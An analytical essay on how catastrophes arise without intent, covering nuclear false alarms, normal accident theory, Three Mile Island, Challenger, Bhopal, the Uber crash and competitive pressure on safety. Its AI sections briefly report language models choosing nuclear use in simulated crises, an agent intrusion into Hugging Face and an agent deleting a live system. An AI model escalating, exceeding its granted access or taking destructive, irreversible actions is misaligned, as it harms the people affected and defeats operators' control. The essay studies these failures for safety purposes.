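The range of the estimates matters more than the averages. If the yearly risk stayed the same for 40 years, the range in the middle column would correspond to a 0.8 to 95 per cent chance of a mistaken launch over that period. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

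One reason for the spread in the estimates is that no false alarm has ever led to a launch, so there is no failure rate to measure. For steps like this, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the times when nothing went wrong. After n harmless alarms, this method gives an average failure probability of 1/(n + 2). Four harmless alarms give one in six, which reflects the starting assumption far more than any evidence about how presidents or generals would act. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but warn that the model leaves out many ways for the system to fail.

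The model's inputs imply an average of only about half a day of crisis a year, yet roughly half of the mean risk comes from those hours. The model also includes a terrorist group whose nuclear attack looks like an attack by the other country. By the median estimates, leaders must decide how to respond to ordinary false alarms more than ten times as often as to alarms that terrorists cause. Some remedies don't depend on anyone's motives. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check a warning, and the model's median yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent.

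### Luck or good safeguards

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American record with nuclear weapons to see whether careful organisations can prevent accidents in dangerous systems or whether, as the sociologist Charles Perrow had argued, some accidents are inevitable. He found so many near misses that he credited luck with much of the country's success in avoiding a nuclear disaster.

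Some safety measures have created new dangers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 was monitoring the American warning radar there so that its crew could report if an attack had silenced the station. If one of its bombs had exploded close enough to the station, both the station and the bomber would have gone silent, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

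Sagan also doubted that the military learned enough from its mistakes. An official history of the Strategic Air Command from 1988 said that its alert operations had been "without incident" until 1966, even though the Goldsboro accident happened in 1961. If the command forgets such accidents, it can't take them into account when judging its own safety.

Others read the same record as a success. Horowitz and colleagues write that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation, and that nuclear states have spent vast sums to prevent it. The Russian government has disputed that Petrov saved the world, saying that no one could have ordered a launch based on a single warning system. On this view, an apparent narrow escape is often a case in which only one or two of several barriers failed.

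The absence of a nuclear war does not prove that the safeguards are reliable. If each of the four alarms from 1979 to 1995 had carried a 1 per cent chance of a launch, the chance of avoiding a launch every time would have been 96 per cent. At 20 per cent each, it would still have been 41 per cent, so the outcome could easily have been the same with very poor safeguards.

A more useful question is how many independent barriers were left each time. In 1979 and 1980 there were several, since satellite and radar data contradicted the computers' warnings and any launch would still have needed the president's decision. Those alarms are decent evidence that the safeguards worked. At Goldsboro only one switch was left, of a type that had malfunctioned before, so Sagan's reading seems better there. The 1983 alarm is harder to judge because nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he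 had reported it as a real attack.

### AI in warning and command

Militaries already use automation to detect missiles and pass on orders, and the debate now is about how much more of this work AI should do. In a study from King's College London, language models playing leaders in simulated crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites that result but argues that it has little to do with how governments behave. It argues that leaders would not hand over the most important decision of their lives, least of all dictators, who already keep such powers to themselves. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and American law calls for keeping a human in the loop.

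Militaries also have less need of AI for nuclear decisions than for other tasks. An army fighting with drones has to find moving targets within minutes, while nuclear planners choose most of their targets long in advance. The essay mentions a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests published by China's military, none of which were for nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, though a government is unlikely to publicize its most sensitive nuclear projects.

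The Cold War gives some reason to think that leaders might delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had gone silent, it would have let a small crew in a bunker launch the missiles. People would still have made the final decision, but the leaders had agreed in advance to hand it to the crew because they feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. Horowitz and colleagues expect the same fear to matter with newer technology, and think that countries that doubt their ability to strike back will be the most willing to accept risky automation.

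The Brookings commentary considers what an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have done in past crises. Soviet doctrine in September 1983 called for a fast response to an attack, but Petrov relied on his own judgement. Two months later, NATO practised preparing for nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders, who could not tell that the warheads were dummies, readied real ones. Leonard Perroots, an American general, advised against responding in kind. An AI system might have recommended an alert or a strike in either case, but this is guesswork. The commentary partly concedes this when it says that a very good system might have chosen restraint. A better system might also have recognised that the warning Petrov saw came from sunlight on clouds.

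Even those who doubt that anyone will give AI launch authority think AI could make war more likely. The AI Frontiers essay describes an arms race that leaves each side feeling less secure, fake images that have already fooled heads of state, and AI-guided hypersonic weapons that could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke conclude that AI in or around nuclear systems has more potential to cause a global catastrophe than swarms of autonomous weapons, because cost and production limits make swarms a poor alternative to existing weapons of mass destruction for now.

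Horowitz and colleagues think that automation used well could reduce accidents and give leaders more time. Their main worry is automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine over their own judgement. Requiring a human to approve every launch doesn't remove this danger, because that person may know only what the machine reports about the attack. Petrov distrusted his warning system partly because it was new and had been rushed into service. An officer whose system had been right for twenty years would have less reason to doubt it, and might confidently report a false alarm as a real attack.

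## How complex systems fail without anyone choosing it

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, although nobody had attacked it and no single fault was serious enough to explain the damage. Charles Perrow started from this accident and concluded that some systems will eventually have accidents like it, however carefully people run them. Sagan tested this view against the American nuclear record. If Perrow is right, serious harm may not require malice or carelessness.

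### Complexity and coupling

In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, Perrow starts from the fact that every part of a system can fail, including its design, its procedures and the people who run it. Engineers know this, so they add alarms and backups. But occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw and that defeats the safeguards.

Perrow calls a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. When a machine on an assembly line breaks down, the work after it stops and the cause is easy to see. But a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one place can show up as a strange temperature somewhere else. Operators often have only indirect readings to work out what went wrong.

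The other property is tight coupling, which means that one event leads quickly to the next. The steps have to happen in a fixed order and without delay, and there are few substitutes for a part that fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take a class and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand why it is failing even if they can't stop it.

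Perrow put the two properties on a chart, with examples in each corner.

| | Simple ("linear") interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Perrow's argument that accidents are unavoidable applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means failures will sometimes combine in ways that operators don't understand at first, and tight coupling means the damage spreads before they work it out. Training and planning help only with combinations that somebody has thought of. A system with just 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and about 3.9 million groups of four. Most of these would be harmless, but nobody can check them all.

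Perrow calls the result a system accident or a normal accident. By "normal" he means that the possibility is built into the system, though such accidents may be very rare. Far more accidents happen because one part fails in a way that engineers already understand, and he thinks people could prevent those.

### Three Mile Island

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. There it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, and the steam drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the reactor's own water at the right pressure, and a relief valve on top opens if the pressure gets too high.

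Perrow counts four failures in the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. He believes the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

1. A maintenance crew was clearing a blockage in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. Water had probably leaked into the air lines that controlled the equipment's valves, which closed. The feedwater pumps stopped just after 4 a.m., and the turbine shut down two seconds later.
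2. Emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, but a closed valve on each line kept the water from reaching the steam generators. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.
3. The reactor's water heated up, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later but stuck open, and cooling water poured out.
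4. A light in the control room showed that the relief valve no longer had the electric power that opened it. The operators took this to mean that it had closed.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began pushing roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators could see the water level in the pressurizer rising, but they had no gauge for the water around the core, because the vessel that held it was always full in normal operation, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. They had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill up, because they would then struggle to control the pressure. So one of them switched off one emergency pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

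The reactor was running short of water. Steam bubbles soon formed around the core and pushed more water up into the pressurizer, which made the operators even surer that the reactor had plenty. More than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes. The main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam, so the operators turned them off to prevent damage, again as their training required.

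The leak ended at 6:22 a.m., when the operators closed a backup valve. Perrow credits a new arrival with the idea, though witnesses disagreed about whose it was. More than half the core melted. The building around the reactor held, and the NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. Studies found no detectable health effects.

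The operators' worst decisions were sensible given what they believed, but they also had evidence of the leak. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and under one of the plant's procedures, 200°F indicated that the valve was open. The operators discounted the reading because a slow leak had already kept the pipe hot for some time. Another procedure had required staff to close the backup valve whenever the pipe passed 130°F, but the President's Commission that investigated the accident found they had not done so. A supervisor told the Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. When shifts changed, nobody systematically checked the valves.

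A similar relief valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. Operators there cut back the emergency water too, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. The operators at Three Mile Island received no clear warning about the incident.

All this makes the accident look more like negligence than Perrow's summary suggests. One of the four failures he lists also mattered less than the others. An operator opened the emergency feedwater valves after eight minutes, and investigators concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome beyond adding to the confusion. Perrow accepts that the company doesn't seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but argues that one would have happened eventually even if it had. Three Mile Island can't prove this, because the company apparently hadn't made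 much effort there.

### Safeguards that create new failures

A company could respond to an accident by adding safeguards. Perrow warns that each safeguard is also a new part that can fail and interact with the rest. In a system of 100 parts, adding one more creates 100 new pairs that could interact. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

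Backups can also fail together. Suppose that a plant has three barriers and each fails once in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million emergencies. But if a single cause disables all three in one emergency out of 1,000, the real risk is about 1,000 times higher than that. In the 1980s a Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had made the same mistake on each one, leaving the sealing rings off the oil plugs.

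Perrow also saw a problem in deciding who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because there's no time to discuss what to do and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Complex systems need decentralised control, since an unexpected combination of small faults makes sense only to the people working close to it, and they need the freedom to depart from the rules. The rule against filling the pressurizer was a central instruction, and the operators at Three Mile Island followed it when they should have broken it. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once, and he saw no clear solution short of expensive redesign.

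### Rival explanations

Some researchers think organisations can run complex, dangerous technology safely, which Perrow doubted. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that rarely end in disaster, which they called high-reliability organisations. They found leaders who took safety as seriously as performance, staff who learned from near misses, and many jobs that overlapped. On a carrier, at least three people share control of the gear that catches landing aircraft, and the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing. The Navy sets aims and training centrally, so it can trust people on the deck to act on their own.

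*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that air traffic control and aircraft carriers don't have the combination of complexity and tight coupling that Perrow described. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The sailor's authority is also limited, because he can stop a landing but can't order one. These are fair objections to using carriers as a model for nuclear plants. But a well-run organisation may create some of its own slack, for example by requiring aircraft to stay far apart, so loose coupling can be a result of good management as well as an alternative explanation for safety.

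The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's barriers against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people at the controls. Others are latent conditions, Reason's term for weaknesses such as poor training or a badly designed warning light, which managers and designers may have created years earlier. An organisation can look for these weaknesses before anything goes wrong, instead of blaming the last person to touch the controls.

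*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, criticises Reason's Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. The criticism applies better to the image of the cheese than to Reason's account, in which a single decision to cut the maintenance budget could open holes in several slices.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that an accident can happen without anything breaking. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because deploying its legs produced a false signal that it had touched down, and its software shut off the engines while it was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as intended, but the designers had overlooked how one would affect the other. The light at Three Mile Island also worked as designed, since it correctly showed that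 the valve had no power.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers first decide what must never happen, such as the engines stopping before the spacecraft lands. They then work out which people, machines, managers and regulators have to prevent it, and what information each needs. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, often because a person misunderstands what the system is doing or a program has incorrect data about it.

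In 2000, contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, killed seven people and made 2,400 ill. One cause was that the government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private companies that replaced it did not have to report bacteria to the responsible ministries. Dulac and colleagues point out that none of the people involved wanted anyone to die.

The approaches lead to different expectations about where accidents will happen, and to different ways of preventing one like Three Mile Island.

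| Approach | Where accidents are likely | What might have prevented Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow's normal accident theory | Complex, tightly coupled systems, even well-run ones | A simpler and more forgiving design, or no plant at all |
| High-reliability research | Organisations that put up with small faults and don't learn from them | Fixing the leaks, clearing the alarms and learning from other plants |
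| Reason's layered defences | Organisations with hidden weaknesses in several barriers | An inspection that found the closed valves and the covered light |
| Leveson's systems approach | Systems in which people or software act on a wrong picture, even if no part has failed | A gauge for the water around the core and a light showing the valve's true position |

Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one way of making systems safer, adding backups. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a safe one, or use plugs that fit only the right socket. They can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink. But Perrow does recommend simpler designs and looser coupling, so the two sides agree more than this criticism suggests. They differ mainly over how much risk would remain, and whether it would be low enough to justify running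 the system.

### Testing Perrow's theory

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is less informative than it sounds, because any risk above zero will produce an accident if we wait long enough, whether in a rope bridge or a reactor. As with nuclear false alarms, a small risk builds up over the years. With 400 reactors running for 40 years, the probability of at least one serious accident is about 80 per cent if each reactor's yearly risk is one in 10,000, but only 1.6 per cent if it is one in a million. To say something specific about complex systems, Perrow has to show that complexity and tight coupling keep the yearly risk above some worrying level.

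After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American regulator improved operator training, instruments and the sharing of experience between plants. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since, over more than 4,000 reactor-years. This is good evidence that each reactor's yearly risk of a meltdown is now below about one in 1,300, since a higher risk would have given less than a 5 per cent chance of such a record. But the record is too short to show whether the risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

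Critics also say that the theory explains few of the worst disasters, and Perrow largely agrees. He doesn't count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers all made large, avoidable mistakes. The chemical plant, aircraft and shipping accidents that he does count killed people, but none was a catastrophe.

Perrow argues that an accident becomes a catastrophe only with bad luck. A chemical leak has to involve a lot of poison or explosive, wind or a spark at the wrong moment, and people nearby who have had no warning. The chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were there and many of the townspeople were out shopping. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal if the other conditions had been present. This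 explanation partly defends the theory, since an accident may be harmless only by chance. It also supports those who doubt that unplanned catastrophes are likely, because so much has to go wrong.

A more serious problem is that the theory is hard to refute. Perrow says that air traffic control was more tightly coupled until new separation rules loosened it. He may well be right, but if researchers can reclassify a system as less risky after it turns out to be safe, no safety record can count against the theory. Before 2000, many people feared that a date fault in computers would set off failures around the world. The failures that occurred stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

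A fair test of Perrow's theory would measure complexity and coupling before counting the accidents. Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both in the petroleum industry and, he says, supported his theory. The study answers the complaint that nobody can measure complexity and coupling, but one industry is limited evidence for a theory about everything from banks to spacecraft.

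Experts disagree on how to classify Chernobyl. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, say it unfolded very much as Perrow had described, although Perrow himself attributes it to avoidable mistakes. Kroll and colleagues cite it both as a disaster in which the parts worked as intended and as the product of a rushed industry that ignored known hazards.

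Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that such disasters are unforeseeable, arguing that people usually knew the risks beforehand and failed to act on them. Perrow reasonably replies that investigators find what they're looking for. Inspectors once declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe, then returned after a gas leak, found it obviously dangerous and fined the company. Investigators rarely visit plants with the same faults that haven't had an accident, so they can't tell how often those faults lead to one. Still, some warnings are specific enough to withstand this objection, such as the stuck valve in Ohio, which had already led operators into the same mistake.

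The dispute matters more for blame than for intent. In Perrow's ideal case, nobody does anything seriously wrong. If such cases have never caused a catastrophe, they are weak evidence that blameless people can cause one. The deadlier accidents involved negligence or recklessness, but the people responsible did not intend the harm.

### Normal accidents in AI

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) brought Perrow's idea into the debate about governing AI. He warned that when a technology spreads quickly or its users face strong competition, people have to balance caution against performance while they're still learning what is safe.

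Bianchi and colleagues placed the AI systems of their time on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled. The systems were complex because nobody could fully predict or explain what a large neural network would do. Older translation programs, for example, worked in separate steps that engineers could check, whereas newer ones use a single network without such steps. The systems were loosely coupled because few people connected one model directly to another. Bianchi and colleagues expected this to change, and thought that a normal accident would then be only a matter of time. They also warned that AI is easy to obtain and that its accuracy is limited.

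The examples are less convincing than the argument. In one, a program translated "good morning" as "attack them" and an innocent man got into trouble with the police. A single bad translation that nobody checked explains this, so it looks like an ordinary failure of one part.

Whether an AI deployment meets both of Perrow's conditions depends less on the model than on what people connect it to and let it do. A model that drafts letters for a person to review is complex but loosely coupled, because the person can throw a bad letter away. The same model meets both conditions if a company lets it change live software or move money without approval, and other programs act on the results before anyone can reverse them. A group of AI agents that act on one another's messages can also meet both conditions. Some have called the 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face a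 normal accident.

An AIhub article objects to explaining such failures by a machine's "autonomous behavior". If an agent deletes a company's live system, people chose its permissions, designed its training and approved its use. This is a good reason to hold those people responsible. But each may have chosen reasonably without knowing what the others chose, and choosing an agent's permissions is very different from choosing to delete the system.

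Recent work on AI safety borrows more from Leveson than from Perrow. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons from Leveson's field and treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the model. Kroll and colleagues argue that a high score on a safety test is evidence about only one part of the system, and that developers who add a filter or a second model to check the first may just be adding another part. If both models learned from similar data, they may miss the same problems, and the second check would then add little protection.

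Kroll and colleagues also reject talk of risk from hypothetical future AI, which they think distracts from how real systems fail. This is a reasonable warning against guessing how machines that don't exist would behave. It is a weaker objection to concern about agents that companies already use, since these are the kind of real system that Kroll and colleagues want people to study.

Putting a person back into the process can loosen the coupling. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a car controlled through a language model should ask the driver to confirm each operation. That works only if automation bias doesn't lead the driver to approve everything. Prosecutors charged the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash with negligent homicide, but in Kroll and colleagues' view, she took the blame for a system she had little chance of controlling. It may be safer to delay an AI agent's irreversible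 actions, or to keep copies of whatever it can delete, because neither measure depends on someone noticing a mistake within seconds.

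## When people accept a risk but do not want the harm

Perrow blamed the Challenger and Bhopal disasters on avoidable mistakes. As far as anyone has shown, nobody wanted people to die in either, so both belong in the Model Penal Code's two lowest levels of culpability, recklessness and negligence.

### Challenger and the drifting standard

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but some boosters came back from early flights with the rings partly eaten away. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, a joint leaked and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

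The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained NASA's decision to keep flying the shuttle by what she called the normalisation of deviance. People in an organisation depart from their own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. When an O-ring came back damaged, engineers acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk and launched again. At each review they compared the damage with what they had accepted last time rather than with the original design. The limit moved a little each time, and nobody had to decide on the whole change at once.

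The warnings were also less clear at the time than they look now. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that a flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. When the damage went beyond what they had accepted, they blamed unusual conditions that were unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage happened so often that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as expected. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, the second ring held each time, so NASA waived its own requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint.

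As with the nuclear false alarms, the shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster before Challenger's last launch were little evidence of safety. If every flight had carried a one in 20 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 29 per cent chance of completing all 24 without one.

Before the Challenger launch, engineers warned that the forecast was too cold for the O-rings, but Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* says they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, describes how a firm rule against launching below 53°F became the weaker remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

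The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster suggested that NASA took increasing risks because it had got away with earlier ones, which would be recklessness. Vaughan disagrees. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because the engineers' analysis and the safe flights had convinced them that the shuttle was safe. If she is right, the years of drift look more like negligence, since people gradually stopped seeing a risk they had once seen clearly. The final decision to launch is harder to excuse, because the managers had just heard the engineers' objection.

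Vaughan also thinks the people who should have stopped the drift had little chance of doing so. NASA grounded the shuttle for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct. But its budget depended on keeping to a schedule, which left no time to study a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers relied on the analysis of the engineers they were reviewing, and the safety staff depended on the wider organisation for money and authority.

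NASA moved or retired the managers responsible and rewrote its procedures. But the safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and some of the other improvements didn't last. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam damaged the shuttle Columbia during launch, and its crew of seven died on the way home. Foam had been coming loose for years. A few days after the disaster, the shuttle programme's manager doubted that foam was the cause and said, "We were comfortable with it." NASA had replaced the people who made the first mistake, but others made much the same one.

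### Bhopal

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. The temperature and pressure rose rapidly, and gas poured out over the city.

The plant had equipment for dealing with this. The table combines the oil industry magazine JPT's description of each safeguard with passages from the company's own investigation, as quoted on the campaign page *UCC's Report*.

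| Safeguard | What it was for | Its state that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keeping the MIC at about 0°C, so that any reaction would be slow | Off since June; the MIC was at 15–20°C |
| Scrubber | Neutralising gas that escaped from the tanks | On standby since 23 October |
| Flare tower | Burning gas that escaped from the tanks | Out of service for maintenance |

The design also called for keeping as little MIC as possible. The plant had stopped making it in October because it already had enough. *The Crime of Union Carbide 07* quotes the company's Indian subsidiary as putting the stock then at about 85 tonnes. The tanks were still full when the plant put the scrubber on standby, though doing so may have seemed reasonable once production had stopped.

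Financial pressure explains many of these choices. The authorities originally approved the plant only to mix pesticides from small amounts of imported ingredients, on a site zoned for light industry. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, competition pushed the company to make the ingredients there too. The plant then lost money, and *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* says that managers cut staff, pay, training and the upkeep of safeguards, including the refrigeration. CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010) adds that untrained workers held critical jobs and that the plant lacked the computerised monitoring of its sister plant in West Virginia. The article is a campaigner's account, but the company's own report confirms the state of the main safeguards.

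Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. A year after the disaster, Steven Weisman's *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility* reported at least 2,000 deaths, and a figure of more than 3,800 is now common. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and another 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. The estimates vary widely partly because nobody measured exposure at the time and many survivors fled the city and never returned. Even the lowest figure is enough to rebut the objection that unwanted accidents kill only a few people at a time.

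Union Carbide instead suggested at a news conference that someone had deliberately pumped water into the tank. It later commissioned a study from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. The firm's Ashok Kalelkar argued in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (1988) that a disgruntled employee had connected a hose directly to the tank.

The main rival theory is that workers were washing out a filter and the water ran back through the pipes. Defenders of the sabotage theory reply that the water pressure was too low, that closed valves would have blocked it, and that investigators found no water when they drilled into the pipe two months later. But nobody knows which valves were open that night, and the hot, high-pressure reaction could have cleared the water from the pipe. The engineer Bloch (2017) instead points to the plant's chronic MIC leaks and unreliable equipment. An Indian critic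 quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* asked why a saboteur would know more about the plant than the company's engineers. Union Carbide also had an interest in blaming someone else. None of this rules out sabotage, but the evidence for it is disputed and comes largely from the company.

Even if the sabotage theory were true, it would not make the deaths intentional. A worker with a grudge might have wanted to ruin a batch of chemicals without imagining that he would poison a city. He also didn't turn off the refrigeration in June or decide how much MIC to store. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* reports that Union Carbide admitted at the same news conference that the refrigeration, an alarm and the flare tower were not working, and that these systems could have prevented or reduced the release.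 So even by the company's account, the number of deaths depended on people who had been trying to save money.

### The Uber crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the death of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by Uber's test car in Arizona in 2018. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a more complicated account than Zwetsloot and Dafoe do.

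The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movements. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. The software's designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them.

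The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false. By then a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

The Volvo that Uber had converted also had its own emergency braking, which Uber turned off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

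Uber was relying on the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one so it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely checked the footage, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The division had more than 1,000 employees and no dedicated safety manager.

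The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing one. Marc Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that anyone who watches a machine drive the same route dozens of times will stop paying attention. The NTSB agreed that automation typically has this effect, which supports Green's view that Uber should have planned for it. The operator still chose to watch television in a moving car. The NTSB's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, 2019).

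The reasons Uber gave investigators were technical, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress the fear of looking worse than competitors. Both explanations could be true, but Uber removed several protections at once without properly assessing the risk. Nine months after the crash it was testing again, with a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45, a second operator, the Volvo brakes on, and without the one-second delay. It had solved the radar problem by changing a frequency. Since these precautions were available all along, it is hard to blame the death on bad luck.

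### When no firm can afford to slow down

A firm may take risks that its managers dislike. Suppose two firms are about to release similar products, and each can run safety tests or skip them. If only one skips them, it reaches customers first and takes $10 million from its rival. Skipping the tests also creates a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $3 billion of damage, an expected loss of $30 million. But each firm is worth only $500 million and would go bankrupt before paying more, so its own expected loss is $5 million.

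The table shows one firm's expected gain or loss in millions of dollars.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | 0 | −10 |
| **Firm skips the tests** | +5 | −5 |

The firm is $5 million better off if it skips the tests, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore skip them and end up worse off than if both had tested. Other people bear the remaining $25 million of expected damage from each firm. Neither firm wants an accident, and both might welcome a rule that made them test.

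Real firms have more choice than this simplified example suggests. Competition helped push Union Carbide into making its own MIC, but large German and Japanese chemical companies would not even store it in large tanks. The pressure doesn't always come from rivals. NASA, for example, was trying to satisfy Congress. Managers who cut corners under pressure are still responsible for what they do, but replacing them may change little if their successors face the same incentives.

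### Krueger and Shah on the word "accident"

These cases fit badly into the common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that this division hides negligence and known side effects. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) To him, "accident" suggests something nobody could have predicted, while "misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He expects similar trade-offs with any unregulated technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders.

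Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thinks "structural", Krueger's preferred word, is more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that no particular person or company was in the wrong. Krueger conceded this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to ask developers to be more careful but to ignore the incentives that make them careless.

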